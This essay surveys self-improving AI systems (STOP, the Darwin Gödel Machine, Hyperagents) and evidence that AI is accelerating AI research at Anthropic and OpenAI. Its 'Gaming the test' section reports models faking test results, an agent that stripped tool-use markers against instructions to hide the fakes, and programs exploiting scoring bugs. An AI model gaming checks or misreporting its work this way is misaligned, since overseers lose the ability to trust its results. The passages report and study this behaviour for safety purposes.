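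For today's AI, the main difficulty is the axioms, because nobody can write down rules that predict how a language model will behave when given a new tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool suited to one setup may confuse an AI working with another.

People often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it, even though they can't prove it useful. This is a reason to doubt Schmidhuber's argument that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, people can't do much about it either. A self-improving program can also try out changes, by running each new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. The score is only an estimate, however. If a version can solve half of all tasks of some kind, its score on 50 of them will typically be off by about 7 percentage points through luck.

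### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used scores this way in an early experiment with language models, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, called an improver, that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Like a self-optimising compiler, the improver could also work on its own code.

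To score an improver, they had it work on a test problem and averaged the scores of the programs it produced. The problem was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten bits. Each string has a label showing whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, but the program isn't given those positions, and some of the labels are wrong. Guessing gets 50 per cent right.

The language model, GPT-4, proposed every change, but only its scaffold, the improver, changed. Each round kept a single improver, which produced the next. The original improver scored 61 per cent, and the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. Many of GPT-4's rewrites kept several good solutions and developed each further, instead of working only on the best. This resembles a technique that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended.

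The improver itself got better in this experiment. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and gave it five problems that had played no part in its development. It beat the original on all five, though by very different amounts. On a problem about satisfying logical conditions, its programs scored 75 per cent and the original's scored 21. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the scores were 22.1 and 20.6. However, Zelikman and colleagues warned that an improver that gets better at other problems won't necessarily get better at rewriting itself. They also didn't think this improver's scaffolds were better than the ones experts could write.

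With weaker language models, the loop made the improver worse on average. GPT-3.5's average score fell, and only 3 of its 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. Some of its ideas, such as randomly replacing text in a few lines, did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. The average score also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more slowly. Whether self-modification helped therefore depended on the language model, which was the one part the loop couldn't change.

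### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to an AI that does ordinary programming work. Their system's name adds Darwin to Gödel because it tries changes out and selects among them, as evolution does. It started with a coding agent made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and edit files. One round of improvement works like this:

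1. A control program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to 200.
5. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

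The control program favours parents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no working offspring gets 0.047, so the program picks it about half as often. This gives low-scoring versions a chance to produce better ones. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, and a system that discarded all such versions would have lost that line.

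The main benchmark was SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects. The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and tested versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
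| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Archive keeps only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The third row shows the comparison run without self-modification. The starting agent wrote all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. This run still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full run, which leaves 11 for self-modification. But the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the comparison run cost about $10,000. Spending more on the comparison run might have narrowed the gap, though probably not by much, since its gains tapered off early.

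Some direct evidence also suggests that the improver got better. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change. This shows that later agents were less likely to make a new agent that couldn't edit code, but not that their successful changes were larger.

The changes were sensible, ordinary engineering. The starting agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, while its descendants could replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. With the same underlying model as the starting agent, the final agent roughly matched OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51 per cent of the same tasks.

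### Whether the gains carried over

An improvement that works only with one model or one test is of little use to a later generation, so Zhang and colleagues ran the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of the tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the new one. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23 to 33 per cent. The new scaffold also raised the score on Polyglot, from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent.

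The best scaffold from the Polyglot run, which the system had developed with o3-mini, did much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Polyglot only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of about one point are weak evidence. The scaffold may mostly have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

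The Polyglot results also show how the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate an agent's ability, because the winner is often lucky as well as good. The best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the full benchmark was probably not much harder than those 50 tasks.

### Hyperagents and the editable improver

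The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, since both involve writing code. This is plausible, but an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants.

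The distinction between product and improver is central to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026). They single out one successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine for measuring the improver directly.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes that successor. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does a task and one that rewrites the whole program, including itself. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the instructions for diagnosing failures, which people had written. A hyperagent can change everything except the language model, the rule for picking parents and the tests.

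The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. On new papers, accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent, and on a new robot task the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original improver made every change, accuracy on the papers was 0 and the robot score was 0.213. The zeros are misleading because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format and got no credit for them, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

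They then tested improvers from these runs on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They stopped each improver from changing further and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good grader. The evolved improvers produced graders with a median accuracy of 63 per cent, while the original improver's median was 0. The gain was almost the same when the researchers transferred only the part that rewrites the program, so the advantage came from the improver. It had added a memory of earlier attempts and a record of which changes had helped.

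This is good evidence of a better improver, but it exaggerates the difference. The first graders also scored zero because of their format, so an improver that fixed the format quickly would look far better than one that didn't. A longer experiment supports this reading. When improvers could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, runs that began with an evolved improver reached 64 per cent and those that began with the original reached 61, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved improver gave the system a head start but no clear advantage in the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-improvement that speeds up.

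### Gaming the test

A program that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that raise the score without doing the job. Zelikman and colleagues found that a mistake in their scoring code let some programs reach an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent by returning answers in an unexpected shape. They also limited how often an improver could call the language model. When nothing enforced these limits, programs that ignored them did better, so the system selected those programs.

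A clearer case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote results for tests it had never run. To stop this, Zhang and colleagues had the software add markers whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was faking. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes because it had removed the markers, against instructions. The fake results were still there, but the check could no longer find them. Another agent made an honest attempt and scored 1.67 out of 2, so a system that selected agents by score would have chosen the one that removed the markers.

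The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which cheated more often when it wasn't hidden. Lenat had protected part of EURISKO from its own heuristics for a similar reason. But a test the program can't change also limits what it can learn to do, since people have to write a new one when the old one stops being useful. Some newer systems rewrite their own tests. Liu and colleagues warn that a program's rising scores on a test it has rewritten don't show that the test is good, and recommend checking such tests against fixed examples with known answers.

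### Gains that hide losses

A single score can also rise while something else gets worse. According to one hyperagent's notes, its 55th paper-reviewing version was right about 63 per cent of papers, the best result so far, but recognised only 38 per cent of the papers that conferences had accepted. The 64th version recognised 64 per cent of accepted papers but was worse at spotting rejected ones, and its overall accuracy was 61 per cent. The 66th overcorrected, accepting 94 per cent of all papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent.

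Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have kept the 55th version, although the 64th might be more useful. Here the system recorded both kinds of error, but a loss in an ability that no test covers would go unnoticed, and later generations would inherit it. More tests reduce the danger, but each one has to be run on every version.

### The rising cost of testing

Small improvements take far more test tasks to detect than large ones. Suppose the old version solves half of all tasks. If the new one solves 60 per cent, testing each version on about 200 tasks is enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If it solves 52 per cent, a gain one-fifth as large, each version needs about 5,000 tasks, or 25 times as many. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number needed, but smaller gains still require much longer tests.

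In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing each version on 5,000 tasks would cost about $29,000, more than the entire run cost. The better agents were also generally more expensive to test because they did more work on each task. A self-improving program that runs out of large gains may therefore spend a growing share of its budget on testing whether it has improved. In Hanson's terms, each improvement takes more work than the last, even if good ideas are no harder to think of.

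It is relatively easy to test whether a new version is better at coding. New training methods take much longer to test, and it is even harder to judge a research proposal before anyone has tried it.

### A test for compounding

Testing an improver takes more resources than testing a product, because each result requires a whole run of improvements. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the old and new improvers the same starting program and budget, testing them on unfamiliar tasks, and separately reporting the resources used to make the new improver.

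To show compounding, researchers would need to compare more than two generations. Suppose an improver makes a second, which makes a third, which makes a fourth. Researchers save all four and have each one improve the same fresh program in several separate trials. If the four raise the program's score by 10, 12, 13 and 13.2 points, each improver is better than the last, but by a shrinking margin. If they raise it by 10, 12, 15 and 19 points, the margin is growing. Because every improver starts from the same program, the results don't depend on whether points are harder to gain near the top of the scale.

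A new improver also has to save at least as much compute as it took to make. If making it takes as much compute as 20 ordinary runs, and it saves a tenth of the compute in each later run, it breaks even only after 200 runs.

Two recent experiments come close to this test. Liu and colleagues report on MetaRSI-v1, which can update its model and data as well as its scaffold. In its second period, it gained 7.2 points with an updated improver and 4.9 with the old one. Over five periods, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points, not counting the resources used for the updates. The updated improver was clearly better in this setting, but the gains shrank over time with both, so the feedback ratio was below 1 even with the better improver.

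*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes the other experiment, which introduced a system called AIDE². One AI agent repeatedly rewrote another that does AI research, and the research agent became more efficient. The researchers then had one of the improved research agents do the rewriting. According to Liu and colleagues, it and the original rewriter had three runs each from the same starting point, and the final scores were about 0.780 and 0.782. The runs were too few and too noisy to show whether either was better, and more would have been too expensive.

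At the price of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, three runs for each of five improvers would cost about $330,000, which large AI companies could afford. But that price assumes a fixed language model. If the improvers could also retrain the model, the cost of training in each run would make the experiment far more expensive.

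## How far AI now speeds up AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors could rewrite only the code around a fixed language model. AI companies can change the model too, and they now use each generation of models to help build the next. None of them runs this process as a controlled experiment, so the evidence comes from the companies' own records, surveys of their staff and an outside assessment of one company, Anthropic.

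Building a model involves writing code, running experiments, choosing what to try and judging the results. These tasks depend on one another, so a company that speeds up only one will soon be waiting for the rest. AI has already greatly changed how code is written and experiments are run. Its effect on choosing what to try and judging the results is harder to establish, and those tasks include much of what people consider the hard part of research.

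### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released Claude Code, an agent that can edit and run programs. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much per day as in 2024.

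Claude also needs less help than it did. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, and finished in about two hours what would normally take a person two or three days.

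Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they brought the next model forward by less than four years.

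Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. He treats a researcher's output, *Y*, as a combination of code, *C*, and everything else, *N*, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

*Y* = *C*ᵝ · *N*¹⁻ᵝ,

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. He sets β at one half. If *C* becomes eight times as large and *N* stays the same, *Y* rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

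In a stricter model, research would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so either the extra code was useful without more of the other work, or much of it was worth little.

Kwa thinks part of the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code may come from AI writing longer code than necessary. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold. Assuming also that AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. He also describes colleagues using AI to write things they would never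 have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of the tasks in a project. His central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Researchers' own estimates are no more reliable. Developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They were using much weaker models and had less practice with them, but their mistake is still a reason to be cautious about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

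### Running experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

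This is subsystem optimisation, and Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Code that experts have already tuned has much less room for improvement, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52.

AI can also repeat other people's experiments. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, an AI system is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached roughly the maximum score fifteen months later.

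According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), until June 2026 agents in the company's research organisation worked less in total than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

A day of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth a day of a person's. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since the count began in January 2025, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of that growth from the effect of agents.

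OpenAI researchers now ask colleagues for help less often, a sign that agents remove real obstacles. Several teams held regular sessions where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions. Messages to one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that people had moved their questions to another channel with human staff.

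A shortage of chips is harder to overcome. In August 2026, OpenAI moved experiments on Astra, its newest model, into a more secure environment because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips used for one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips, as one would expect if researchers already had more experiments planned than they could run. Anthropic has also reported having far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

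### Choosing what to try

In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Results were scored from 0 per cent, if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation.

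The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score the answers. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure came with a way to measure it, so an agent could try an idea and see whether it worked.

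An example from mathematics is less like ordinary tuning. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as distance. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that computer scientists had sought for decades. It finds a minimum spanning tree without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

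This is strong evidence that AI can do more than refine what people have already designed, because it invented a new algorithm that people had failed to find for an old problem. But people chose the problem and stated it exactly, and anyone with the right expertise can check the proof. To check an idea for a better training method, researchers have to try it, and a trial on a large model may take weeks.

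It therefore matters whether AI can recognise a promising idea before anyone has tested it. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), measures this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experts had labelled the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to 50 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

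Luck alone typically moves a score on a test of this size by about 5 points. The original 60 per cent is therefore only weak evidence of ability, and a score slightly below 50 doesn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. A model could also lose points by being right where the experts were wrong, but the simplest explanation for these scores is that the models have little of the judgement the test measures. GPT-6.2 Astra could find the main ideas for a famous algorithm and still fail to pick the proposal that experts preferred.

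Poorer judgement means running more experiments to get the same number of successes. Suppose that one proposal in each pair would succeed and the other would fail, and that the experts' labels are correct. Someone who picks correctly 77 per cent of the time gets 77 successes from 100 experiments. A model that picks correctly 60 per cent of the time needs about 128 experiments to get as many. A company with plenty of chips could tolerate running the extra 28.

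Choosing from a long list is much harder. If the best of 1,024 ideas has to win ten comparisons in a row to be selected, its chance is about 7 per cent with the people's accuracy and about 0.6 per cent with the model's. AI makes such lists longer because it produces ideas so easily. Good judgement may therefore become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work, especially if the supply of chips limits how many ideas a company can test.

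Anthropic has more encouraging evidence on smaller choices. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each answer was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

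The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so the models had an easy standard to beat. Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. With scores of 64 and 20 per cent, a model would choose better than a researcher more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The improvement since November is still important, because most of a day's research consists of such small decisions.

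People still make the larger decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' work in August 2026, even though the agents were doing more of every category of work than in January. Anthropic doubts that this will hold AI back for long. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, an AI with mediocre judgement could still do most of the work between breakthroughs.

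### Judging the results

Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code line by line, because Claude too often invents something that doesn't work. Writing code faster doesn't make checking it faster. If a team used to spend a tenth of its time reviewing code and now produces eight times as much, reviewing it all at the old pace would take four-fifths of its time. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

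AI can take over some of the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it goes in. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is an improvement, though most would still have got through.

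Besides finding bugs, judging an experiment means deciding whether its result would hold up in a larger model and whether to spend more computing power on it. OpenAI says that people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic says that people are still better at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Neither company has published a test of this ability like the ones for coding or choosing a next step.

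Researchers may also lose track of work they no longer do themselves, which would leave them unable to give an AI much guidance. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the whole research process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

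Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation, in which METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for this figure is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

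METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. AI would then be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.6.

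Another possible explanation is that Anthropic made one unusually good model, which could happen without help from AI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a jump with no change in pace could explain the results for the public models alone, but not the results once METR's unreleased models are included. Both readings leave some acceleration after Mythos, though dprkay's makes it smaller.

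Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on that kind of task. Anthropic's index could likewise have risen faster because the company's training came to resemble the benchmarks more closely, and models now score close to the maximum on many of those benchmarks.

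METR saw other evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but before publication Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. The removed material includes the reasons for crediting AI with 80 per cent, so outsiders have to trust METR on that point more than on the acceleration itself. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

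Anthropic's private figures agree with METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

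METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this might change soon. So progress at Anthropic seems to have almost doubled while people still made the main decisions.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic range from eight times as much code to less than twice as much progress. These estimates can all be right because they measure different things. Writing more code raises a researcher's productivity by a smaller factor than it raises code output. Higher productivity then speeds up AI progress by a still smaller factor, because progress also depends on chips.

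In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much faster software would have to improve. She is a researcher at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute one unit per year, doubling the total to four while computing power still adds one would require software to add three, three times as much as before. If software used to contribute twice as much as computing power, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

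Better software requires both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power continues its earlier trend, the speed-up in software is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Researchers would therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers would have to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report for their newest internal models.

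Anthropic has said that doubling the overall pace would require about ten times the gain it observed, which means researchers working about 40 times as fast. Others think a smaller speed-up would be enough. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that puts it at about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5 times and cites a figure of about 8 times from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

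The table shows what each estimate would mean for overall progress, assuming progress rises as a fixed power of the researchers' speed, as in Kwa's formula.

| Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed if researchers are 2.5 times as fast | If 4 times | If 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (Kwa) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 (Redwood Research) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 8 (AI Futures Project) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
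| 40 (Anthropic) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If AI research progresses 1.6 times as fast with AI's help as without it, as METR's figures imply, AI could be making researchers about 2.4 times as fast under Kwa's formula or about 12 times as fast under Anthropic's. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show how much AI speeds up each researcher. The formulas also lead to very different forecasts. For progress to be four times as fast, researchers would have to work about 12 times as fast under Kwa's formula, but 1,600 times as fast under Anthropic's.

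### Will the acceleration continue?

A company that improves its models at a constant 1.9 times the old rate is moving faster than before, but it is no longer accelerating. In two years, it will make as much progress as it would have made in 3.8 years at the old rate. If its pace instead rises to 3.6 times the old rate in the second year, it will make 5.5 years' worth of progress. METR measured only one change of pace, so its result is consistent with either case.

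Cotra expects the pace to keep rising because faster research will produce better models, which will speed up research again. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too, so outsiders can't check whether METR gave enough weight to chips or human review.

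The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but loses too much to friction to cause a fast takeoff. The figures on Anthropic give this argument some support, because most of the gain in code output is lost before it speeds up progress. In Kwa's model, eight times as much code yields 2.8 times as much research, which by Greenblatt's formula makes progress 1.8 times as fast.

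But friction alone won't necessarily stop the acceleration. Lambert's conclusion holds only if the losses are large enough to keep the feedback ratio below 1, or if they grow as the easier parts of the work disappear. Losses from human review seem to be growing in this way. At OpenAI, technical support has become less of a bottleneck because agents now solve many of the problems that used to hold researchers up.

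Experts have reacted very differently to METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, it surprised many people, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while many sceptics remain unconvinced.

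One of the doubters, a researcher named Yang, told Der Spiegel before METR's report came out that in genuine recursive self-improvement, people would give an AI a single instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and it would divide the work into smaller tasks and carry them out. He said today's models can't do this, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. This is a high standard, because research could speed up enormously while people still chose the goals, as long as they could choose quickly and well.

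OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would come closer to Yang's standard. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. An outside group could test such a system by giving it and a team of experienced researchers the same number of chips, letting each choose its own projects for several months, and comparing how much their models improved.
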